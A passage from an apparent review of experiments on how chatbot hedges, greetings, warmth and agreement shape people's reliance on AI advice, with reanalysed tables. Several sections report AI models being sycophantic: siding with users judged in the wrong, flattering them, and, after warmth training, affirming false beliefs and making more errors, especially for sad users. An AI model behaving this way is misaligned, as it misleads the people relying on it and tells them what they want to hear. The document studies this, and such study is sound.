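In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. People's confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a chatbot that expresses doubt when that probability is low. In those cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the normal explanations.

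However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Someone can learn from a good hedge that "Venezuela" is doubtful and still have no better idea that the answer is "Colombia". How useful the hedge is then depends on whether the person can look the answer up, ask someone else or postpone the decision.

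Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This matters for experiments on warmth, because greetings, praise and offers of further help all make a reply longer. The extra length in Steyvers and colleagues' study came from reasons rather than pleasantries, so pleasantries may not have the same effect, but an experimenter who compares a long warm reply with a short neutral one can't rule out an effect of length.

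### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and chosen them so that half were wrong. A control group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

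The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged. A hedge therefore gave no information about whether an answer was accurate.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

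For the group without AI, agreement is the share of answers that happened to match the search engine's. Of the two hedged groups, only the first-person one differed significantly from the control group, and Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 in the impersonal group.

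Hedges also seem to have led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But overall, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in their use of sources. Access to the AI made a much larger difference. People without it searched for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% in the control group, and finished sooner.

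Kim and colleagues also report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right and wrong. For yes-or-no questions, these accuracies give the shares of right and wrong advice people accepted, which are enough to calculate d′ and c.

| Answers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| Impersonal group, all answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 | −0.73 |
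| First-person group, all answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 | −0.67 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.31 | −0.81 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |

Hedging appears to improve discrimination when the groups are compared, since the first-person group accepted far fewer wrong answers than the control group and no fewer right ones. Within each group, however, people were less willing to accept hedged answers than unhedged ones, whether the advice was right or wrong, and d′ either stayed level or fell. The gap between the percentages of right and wrong advice accepted grew slightly in both groups, so the within-group figures don't clearly show a change in discrimination in either direction. They do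 show a shift in acceptance bias, which is the most one would expect from hedges that carry no information.

The difference between groups then needs another explanation. Even when wrong answers had no hedge, the first-person group accepted 56.4% of them, compared with 67.0% in the control group. People may be more careful with all of an AI's answers if it sometimes expresses doubt. The difference could also be due to chance, since Kim and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and everyone saw the same eight answers, four right and four wrong.

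Random hedges can still help if the AI is wrong often enough. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points when the answer was right and raised it by about 15 when the answer was wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is roughly 70%. Kim and colleagues' search engine was right half the time by design, which favoured hedging. But the hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were right only 36% of the time, so if people responded to them in the same way, even those weakly informative hedges would improve overall accuracy.

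### Scores and highlights in place of phrases

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted Kim and colleagues' questions and measures, but showed the AI's uncertainty with scores or highlights instead of in words. In the experiment, 192 people received eight medical questions, four with correct AI answers and four with incorrect ones. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlights on the words the model had been least sure of. The scores came from the model itself, so they could in principle help people spot errors.

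None of the displays made participants reliably more accurate. All four groups answered between 61.7% and 65.7% of the questions correctly. The highlights increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw them accepted 88.6% of the right answers and 57.3% of the wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% for people who saw no uncertainty. Users of warm version A in the earlier example also accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers.

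The diagram didn't change how often participants agreed with the answers, but it reduced checking. Villavicencio and colleagues logged what participants opened. Those with the diagram clicked on links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and also ran fewer searches. A detailed account of an answer's weak points may have felt like a substitute for checking it. The researchers suggest that the model's scores were too confident to be much use, which would explain why people gained nothing from them. Because the scores and highlights differ from phrases like "I'm not sure, but", the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to verbal hedges based on the same information.

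### When tentative wording sounds confident

Users have to notice a hedge before it can influence them. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 short chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. An AI tool had written eight in a confident tone and seven in a tentative one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the chatbot sounded confident and whether they would follow its advice.

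Denecke and Gabarron report that participants generally found the chatbot confident whichever tone it used. Grouping their averages for each reply by tone and accuracy shows a clearer pattern.

| Type of reply | Number of replies | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident tone | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right, tentative tone | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong, confident tone | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
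| Wrong, tentative tone | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Confidence ratings differ between right and wrong advice but hardly at all between tones. Participants may have used "sounds confident" to express general approval. The tentative replies may also have been too mild to register, since a single "probably" is a much weaker signal than an opening "I'm not sure". One read "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", followed by a plain instruction to rest and drink more water.

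The confidence ratings in effect served as a manipulation check, and the replies failed it. The study therefore can't show that hesitant wording has no effect on people who notice it. Its statistical tests don't address that question either, because they relate how confident each reply sounded to how willing people were to follow it, rather than comparing confident with tentative replies.

Willingness to follow wrong advice was 3.7 for the tentative tone and 2.6 for the confident one, but the replies differed in content as well as tone. One of the confident replies claimed that heartburn is never dangerous, which many people would reject in any tone. With five wrong replies in all, shown to everyone in the same order, the effect of soft wording cannot be separated from the effect of the advice itself.

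The participants were also imagining symptoms they did not have, and their answers had no consequences. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that such self-reports can differ widely from behaviour. Their participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the AI's linked sources, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

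## Friendly greetings and the decision to rely, 2024

*Rel-A.I.* tested whether a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" makes people more willing to rely on the answer that follows. Zhou and the rest of the team from the Marvin experiments, joined by two new colleagues, reused their trivia game and recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each experiment.

Participants again saw only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I believe it's...", and chose between relying on the hidden answer and looking it up later. The scoring was unchanged.

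To test greetings, the researchers had each participant play with two agents. Each agent answered 30 questions, using five confident phrases, 20 moderately confident ones and five hesitant ones. The only difference was that one agent opened a random half of its replies with a greeting. Participants also rated each agent's warmth, competence and human-likeness from 1 to 5. Because each participant played with both agents, the comparison accounts for some people relying on agents more than others do.

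### What the greetings changed

| Greeting | Warmth | Competence | Human-likeness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +15.3% | +2.87 |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +6.0% | +1.13 |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +4.4% | +2.53 |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +5.3% | +0.13 |
| "I can assist you with that." | +12.7% | +4.8% | −8.0% | +1.73 |
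| Average | +33.2% | +8.1% | +4.6% | +1.68 |

The paper gives all these changes as percentages, but the reliance figures are percentage points. Fifty people answering 30 questions each make 1,500 decisions per agent, and every reliance figure for a single greeting matches a whole number of decisions out of 1,500. "I'm happy to help!" added 43 decisions to rely, and "I'm here to help" added two. On average, each participant relied on the greeting agent about 0.5 more times over 30 questions.

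The changes in ratings appear to be averages of each person's percentage change, which are biased upwards. A move from 2 to 3 counts as a 50% rise, but a move from 3 to 2 counts as only a 33% fall, so the average can be positive even when ratings only vary at random. The rise in warmth ratings is too large and consistent to dismiss for this reason, but random variation could account for much of the 8% rise in competence ratings.

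The researchers report every increase in reliance as statistically significant except the one for "I'm here to help". That is surprising for "Thank you for the question!", which added only 17 decisions to rely. If the decisions were independent, chance would often produce a gap of two points between two sets of 1,500. Comparing people with themselves makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to make the smallest effects convincing. The average increase is better supported, because reliance rose with all five greetings, by a total of 126 decisions out of 7,500.

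The average also understates a greeting's effect on the reply it opens, because half of the greeting agent's replies had no greeting. If those replies were unaffected, the replies with a greeting gained about 3.4 points on average, and those with "I'm happy to help!" gained about 5.7.

*Rel-A.I.* also describes a version with three agents that shows this more clearly. One had an anonymous name, Agent37821. The other two were called Gordon and Marvin, and Marvin opened half its replies with "I'm happy to help!" The table shows how often participants relied on each agent.

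| Phrase in the reply | Agent37821 | Gordon | Marvin, all replies | Marvin, greeted replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| Moderately confident | 47.4% | 49.3% | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| Hesitant | 6.4% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% |

The greeting had the most effect when Marvin's replies were moderately confident. Participants relied on 57.4% of these replies when they included a greeting, which implies about 48% when they didn't, close to Gordon's 49.3%. The greeting seems to have increased reliance on the reply it was attached to, but not on Marvin in general.

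Greetings didn't make people overlook hedges either. The gap in reliance between confident and hesitant phrases was about 78 points for Gordon and 82 points for Marvin's replies with greetings. Greetings had a much smaller effect than certainty phrases. Over all 30 questions, reliance was 49.1% for Gordon and 51.3% for Marvin, a difference of 2.2 points. Reliance differed by nearly as much, 2.1 points, between Agent37821 and Gordon, neither of which used a greeting.

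### Where the 30% comes from

The abstract of the version of *Rel-A.I.* published in 2025 gives a much larger figure. It states that polite expressions cause participants to see the models as more competent and "in turn, rely 30% more on their generations". A reader would naturally take this to mean that adding "I'm happy to help!" raises reliance by 30%.

The 30% figure comes from a comparison between users. The researchers grouped participants by how their ratings of the greeting agent differed from their ratings of the control agent. Reliance differed by 30% between groups, depending on how competent people found the agent. But an agent had greeted people in every group, so the greeting can't explain the difference between them.

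The paper's regression suggests that the effect of a greeting should be much smaller. Each extra point of perceived competence on the five-point scale was associated with about 15 percentage points more reliance, so a 30-point gap in reliance corresponds to two points of competence. Ratings in the three-agent version averaged about 3, so an 8% rise is about a quarter of a point. Even if perceived competence caused reliance, the greetings would add just under four percentage points, compared with the measured average of 1.7.

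The paper's correlations also look stronger than the relationship between a person's ratings and behaviour, because averaging people into groups cancels out most individual differences. Across the groups, changes in reliance correlated 0.96 with perceived competence, 0.78 with warmth and 0.93 with human-likeness, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In the regressions, which use 750 ungrouped observations, competence alone accounts for 33% of the variation in reliance, warmth for 7% and human-likeness for 6%. Those shares correspond to correlations of about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.25.

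When the researchers put ratings of competence, warmth and human-likeness into one regression, only competence still predicted reliance. The coefficients for warmth (−0.008) and human-likeness (0.001) were not distinguishable from zero. So among people who found an agent equally competent, those who found it warmer did not rely on it more.

This fits the idea that warmth works through perceived competence, as Lee and See feared. But participants rated the agents in a debriefing after the game, so someone who had just relied on an agent 20 times may have called it competent for that reason. In the three-agent version, Marvin averaged 3.46 for warmth and Gordon 2.68, but their competence ratings were nearly identical, at 3.07 and 3.05. If the small extra reliance on Marvin was real, a rise in perceived competence is very unlikely to have caused it.

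According to the ratings, none of the five greetings made the adviser seem less competent. This counts against the idea that warmth has that effect for advisers, as it often does when people judge each other.

### What the hidden answers leave out

The game hid the answers, so participants couldn't catch mistakes. Someone who sees "I'm happy to help! I believe it's Venezuela" can check Venezuela against what they know about South America, but participants saw only the question, the greeting and the phrase. As with the certainty phrases, hiding the answers may exaggerate the effect of wording. It could also weaken the effect, because people had no reason to care about an answer they would never see.

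The experiment can't separate acceptance bias (a general tendency to accept answers) from discrimination (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones), because participants had only the wording to go on. The 1.7-point rise shows that they were more willing to rely on the agent, not that they relied on it too much. Under the game's scoring, relying more would raise their expected score whenever the agent was more likely to be right than wrong. Later experiments, in 2026, used a warm tone in wrong answers that people could read.

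The stakes were also low, since the instructions told participants that their score would not affect their pay. Participants could choose to look an answer up without actually having to do it, while someone at home who wants to check a chatbot's answer has to search for it. People might well rely on the chatbot more when checking takes effort, and a friendly greeting might then matter more or less than it did in the game.

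Participants also met both agents in the same session, which makes the comparison more precise but the greeting more noticeable than it would be to someone who uses a single chatbot. Some participants may have guessed what the experiment was about.

### Seeing ChatGPT as intelligent or as having feelings

Further evidence on competence comes from a study in which people did see the advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people in the United States which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from people who had done the task before, which let the researchers control the advice's accuracy. The advice was always a bare answer, such as "ChatGPT's choice: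 Germany", with little or no tone.

Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states, on scales from 1 to 100. The ratings fell into two clusters, intelligence (states such as memory, planning and reasoning) and experience (feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt). ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent changed their answers to match its advice more often, while those who attributed more subjective experience to it did so somewhat less often. The second relationship was weaker and only just statistically significant in the main test, although a Bayesian analysis supported it more firmly. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts.

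Participants in the study also said how likely they thought ChatGPT was to be conscious. Those who thought it more likely said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (correlation 0.25), but they took its advice no more often, and possibly slightly less (correlation −0.10).

None of this made the participants more accurate. They were right 62.7% of the time before the advice and 63.1% after it, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. When a person and an adviser disagree on a question with two options, one of them must be right, so these averages are enough to estimate how well people chose. Participants accepted roughly 60% of the advice that contradicted them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. Those who believed ChatGPT was intelligent took more of its advice, though it was no more accurate than the participants were, so their greater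 reliance reflected a readiness to accept advice rather than skill at judging it.

Experience differs from warmth, though. The cluster includes resentment and fear, and people can find a chatbot cheerful without supposing that it feels cheerful. The study therefore doesn't show that friendliness puts people off. It does support *Rel-A.I.*'s finding about competence, using a task in which people saw the advice and had to give up their own answer to follow it. Neither study varied only how competent the adviser seemed, so in both cases people inclined to follow advice may also be inclined to rate its source highly.

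In a later experiment, participants rated the AI before deciding whether to rely on its advice. *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) had 397 people in Britain describe the ideal partner for two joint tasks by assigning weights to traits such as competence and trustworthiness. They then received AI advice, rated the AI and revised their descriptions. In both tasks, participants who thought the AI more intelligent relied on its advice more. Those who thought it more socially capable relied on it less, though the difference was statistically significant only when the task depended on having a trustworthy partner. Because choosing a partner is a social judgment, unlike guessing a country's population, this is a stricter test of the idea that social skill wins people over.

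The order of events makes it harder to argue that people rated the AI as intelligent because they had followed it. However, perceived intelligence correlated so closely with reported trust (0.92 in one task and 0.94 in the other) that Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues dropped trust from their analysis. People who call an AI intelligent may mean little more than that they liked its advice. If so, "perceived competence" partly measures approval, and its strong link with reliance explains less than it seems to about why people follow an adviser.

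## Separating friendliness from agreement and from error, 2025 to 2026

The greetings in *Rel-A.I.* did not change the advice itself. But people who worry that friendly chatbots mislead users are usually worried about whole products, and a product designed to be friendly may differ from a plain one in more than tone.

A warm model could lead more people to believe wrong answers in three ways. Its tone could make wrong answers more convincing, it could be more sycophantic, or the training that made it friendly could have made it less accurate even for users who give no opinion of their own. Only the first requires users to judge the advice differently. In the other two cases, they could be just as careful as before and still be wrong more often.

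### A cheerful financial adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, compared two personalities for a chatbot that discusses shares. They instructed one version to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious, reserved and somewhat anxious. Participants played an invented investor, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. They told the chatbot what this investor wanted, talked with it about four companies, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Each participant did this with both versions.

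The experiment recorded hypothetical choices as well as trust. The researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating their willingness at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the adviser that gave worse advice.

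The evidence that the advice was worse is thin. It comes mainly from the participants' rankings, and the researchers report no test of the difference between the average correlations, 0.26 and 0.12. Ranking four companies at random produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.58. With about 30 rankings per adviser, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 0.15 between the two averages, which is close to the actual gap of 0.14.

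The evidence on trust is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Emotional trust, meaning how content people felt about relying on the adviser, was nearly the same for both advisers (5.15 and 5.04). It differed significantly only among participants whose preferences both advisers had mostly understood, and that group's averages are consistent with it having just 17 people. Ratings of the advisers' knowledge hardly differed.

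Even a solid result would not show that tone was responsible, because the advisers also differed in what they told participants. Takayanagi and colleagues found that the extroverted adviser emphasized the attractions of an investment and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced account. Someone who isn't told about a company's debts can choose badly whatever the adviser's tone. Seven of the 31 participants also described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful and the conscientious one as less confident, so expressed confidence varied too.

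### Agreement in a plain voice and a friendly one

To separate the effects of agreement and friendliness, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied them independently in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken that person's side. In one dispute, someone shares the news of their wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after the host's wife had a miscarriage, and the host's wife spends the rest of the day in tears.

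The 804 participants each imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read one AI reply. The reply said they were or weren't in the wrong, and was written either plainly or in the style of a close friend. In the Christmas dispute, both friendly replies began with "Hey there", and the friendly reply that criticised the participant ended with reassurance and a heart emoji. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

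The full estimates are in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). In the table, the effects of a friendly style on approving replies are sums of two of these estimates. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, except moral trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Effect of approval, plain style | Effect of friendly style on critical replies | Effect of friendly style on approving replies |
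|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.07 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.61 | +0.41 | −0.22 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.23 | −0.34 |

Approval made people much surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. The friendly style had no detectable effect on either judgement. For critical replies, the 95% confidence interval for the friendly style's effect on how sure people were that they had been right runs from −0.16 to +0.47. A small effect is therefore possible, but it is unlikely to be even a quarter as large as the effect of approval.

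If the forum's verdicts were correct, the approving replies were wrong and the critical ones were right, so the experiment tested friendliness with both wrong and right advice. Friendliness didn't noticeably change how readily people accepted either. This is evidence against the idea that friendliness makes people accept more advice overall or makes them worse at telling right advice from wrong. However, the ratings measured opinions about an imagined dispute, not acceptance of a factual answer.

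One weakness is that the friendly versions changed some of the content as well as the tone. The plain critical reply to the Christmas dispute called the person's actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity might be why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The friendly version said the announcement "might have felt a bit insensitive" and that the person probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. If friendliness made criticism easier to accept but the softer wording weakened the criticism, these effects could have cancelled out.

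In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight exchanges. The researchers told one chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, and told both to be polite, respectful and empathic. Approval raised people's belief that they had been right by 1.03 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49. Agreement can evidently change people's judgement without a difference in friendliness.

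Neither experiment had a neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues compared only approving and disapproving replies because they found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves, rather than from approving replies making them complacent.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants 30 kinds of decision task, covering moral and non-moral questions, both simple and complex. The AI flattered users and gave them more reasons for the choice they already favoured than for the alternatives. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, though most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the information in the advice generally influenced choices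 more than the sycophancy did.

That may also help explain the stronger results in the Reddit disputes. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, the information most likely to change someone's mind about a quarrel. A flattering adviser is likely to do less damage if it still mentions the opposing considerations.

### Why praise can make agreement seem insincere

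The friendly style affected how people saw the AI, but it didn't change their judgements of the dispute. In the plain style, the approving AI scored 0.61 points higher than the critical one on moral trust, which measures whether an adviser seems honest, genuine and well-meaning. In the friendly style, the two scored almost the same. This interaction between style and approval was the only effect of style that remained significant in the published version after a correction for testing several outcomes. The apparent effects on willingness to use the AI again are less certain.

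Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern with 224 people who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. All the chatbots began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Some then shifted to the participant's side, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while others kept presenting both. Some chatbots of each kind were complimentary, saying things like "That's an excellent point!", and others were neutral and professional. Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

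| Manner | Shifted to the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Shifting made the chatbot seem less authentic when it gave compliments and more authentic when it didn't. The paper's abstract reports the same pattern for trust, but that result is indirect. People who found a chatbot authentic also tended to trust it, and Sun and Wang used this relationship to estimate how much the difference in authenticity would change trust. Because participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, people who simply liked the chatbot may have rated it highly on both.

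Sun and Wang propose that people accept one sign of approval at face value but look for a motive when several come together. When a chatbot adopts a user's opinion in a neutral tone, the user may think that their argument persuaded it. One participant whose neutral chatbot shifted towards their view was sure that it hadn't agreed because of its programming, and wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". In fact, the researchers had instructed it to agree. When a chatbot also praises everything the user says, its agreement looks like part of an attempt to please. Among participants whose chatbot both complimented them and shifted towards their view, 26 wrote sceptical comments, and one compared it to a human "yes man". Compliments arouse less suspicion when the chatbot keeps presenting both sides, because it clearly isn't just telling users what they want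 to hear.

Shifting also provoked less irritation and fault-finding, and compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social companion. Both differences were associated with higher trust on at least some measures, so it would be wrong to conclude that people simply distrust compliments.

The reversal needs confirmation. The statistical evidence for it is modest (p = 0.033), and participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones, at 4.97 compared with 4.81 on a seven-point scale, although the gap had been 0.70 in a pretest. It would be surprising if such a small perceived difference in manner reversed the effect of agreement. But the two experiments support each other, since the approving AI in the Reddit study also gained less moral trust when it was friendly.

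Neither result shows that friendliness protects people from sycophancy. Sun and Wang asked about a matter of opinion, so no advice was right or wrong. In the Reddit disputes, where people judged their own conduct, approval changed their judgements about as much in the friendly style as in the plain one, despite earning little extra moral trust. People can apparently suspect an adviser's motives and still be influenced by its advice.

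### Training for warmth and the rise in errors

Cheng and colleagues decided whether each chatbot would approve or disapprove, so its style could not change its verdict. Developers who train a model to be friendlier do not control its answers in this way. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how such training affects a model's answers.

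The researchers collected real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to be warmer while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune, or further train, five finished language models. These were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, all since superseded by newer models.

Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote replies to sound warm, much as Yazan and colleagues did with replies about plants and other subjects. Participants in the Yazan experiment read the rewritten replies, so the answers stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues used theirs only to train models, which then wrote their own answers to new questions.

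The warm models had higher error rates than the original models, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on those about conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. Overall, the error rate rose by 7.43 points, a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models made more errors, but the warm models were affected more, which widened the gap between them to 11 points. Agreement with the user seems to account for only about four of those points. The rest of the gap was there even when the user expressed no opinion, so warmth training increased both sycophancy and ordinary error.

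The gap also depended on the feelings users expressed. When they expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn from human writing that kindness and honesty can conflict, since people often soften hard truths for a struggling friend, but they did not test this explanation. If the pattern holds in real products, a warm chatbot would give less accurate answers to people who turn to it when they are unhappy.

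Further training can damage a model whatever the style, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. Answer length doesn't explain them either. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left a 6.99-point increase in errors. Except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

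The training replies contained empathy, informal language and validation. Validation is close to agreement, so the models may have learned some of their sycophancy directly from those replies. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer would have this effect, and other training methods might avoid it.

They also instructed three of the original models to be warm, without further training. This caused smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy, but when users stated false beliefs, the losses reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. An instruction about tone can therefore also change the advice, which is a risk in studies that create a warm condition by instructing a live chatbot, as Takayanagi and colleagues and Sun and Wang did.

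All these figures describe models, not users. The questions came from standard test sets, another AI model marked most of the answers, and nobody had to decide whether to believe them. A warm model's extra errors mislead people only if people accept them, and the study does not show whether warmth affects how likely that is.

### How errors and acceptance combine

A chatbot can mislead more people by making more errors or by making its errors more convincing. If each user asks one question, then

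share of users misled = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users accept

In the following invented example, users accept 40% of wrong answers in a neutral tone and 53% in a warm one.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Users misled per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Warm tone, same answers | 10% | 53% | 5.3 |
| More errors, neutral tone | 20% | 40% | 8 |
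| More errors and a warm tone | 20% | 53% | 10.6 |

Doubling the errors misleads four more users in 100, and the warm tone alone misleads 1.3 more. Together they mislead 6.6 more, because users see twice as many errors and are also readier to accept them. If errors rose by 60%, the average increase Ibrahim and colleagues measured, instead of doubling, the chatbot with both changes would mislead about 8.5 users in 100 in total.

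These figures cover only the harm from wrong answers. In the earlier example, users of warm version A also accepted more right answers than users of the neutral chatbot, 88% rather than 80%. On yes/no questions, they would decide correctly 79.8% of the time even with the doubled error rate, compared with 78% for users of the neutral chatbot. Users of warm version B, who accepted more wrong answers but no more right ones, would decide correctly only 73.4% of the time. So even when a friendly chatbot misleads more than twice as many people, its overall effect depends on whether users have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

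The formula also treats all errors as equally convincing. But a sycophantic error repeats something the user already believes, so the user will probably accept it more readily than other errors. Whether that user has been misled is debatable, because the chatbot failed to correct a mistake rather than causing one.

Suppose half the participants in an experiment use an ordinary model and half use one trained to be warm, and the share misled rises from 4% with the ordinary model to 8% with the warm one. The warm model may have made twice as many errors while users accepted the same share of them, or it may have made no more errors while users accepted 80% of them instead of 40%. Better training would address the first problem, and a plainer tone or a warning would address the second. Counting each model's errors would help distinguish the two explanations, but the models may also make different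 mistakes, some easier to spot than others.

To measure the effect of tone, an experimenter has to show both groups the same right and wrong answers and change only the wording around them. This design leaves out any errors that warmth training adds. Even if a warm tone doesn't affect acceptance in such an experiment, a chatbot trained to be warm could still mislead twice as many people by being wrong twice as often.

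## The first direct tests of a warm against a neutral chatbot, 2026

In 2026, Yazan and colleagues published *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment that can isolate the effect of tone. People saw the same right and wrong answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and the researchers recorded which answers they then chose. People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers, but they also seem to have agreed more with its right ones, which makes the result harder to interpret. The same team also tested a warm assistant that argued against experts, and two students wrote theses on related questions.

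### Six questions and two tones

The 199 participants, recruited through the online panel Prolific, each answered six multiple-choice questions. Every question page displayed the chatbot's answer, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. They then had to say which option the chatbot had picked, which made its answer hard to overlook. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, randomly selected, and used either the warm or the neutral chatbot for all six questions.

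| Question (shortened) | Right answer | Chatbot's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which investment firm committed a $5 billion India fund in 2025? | None | BlackRock |
| Which country has the most forest per person? | Suriname | French Guiana |
| When did a country first recognise internet access as a basic human right? | 2009 | 2000 |
| Which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror? | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants |
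| Which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity? | Colombia | Venezuela |
| Which single man-eating animal has killed the most people? | The Champawat tigress | The *Anopheles* mosquito |

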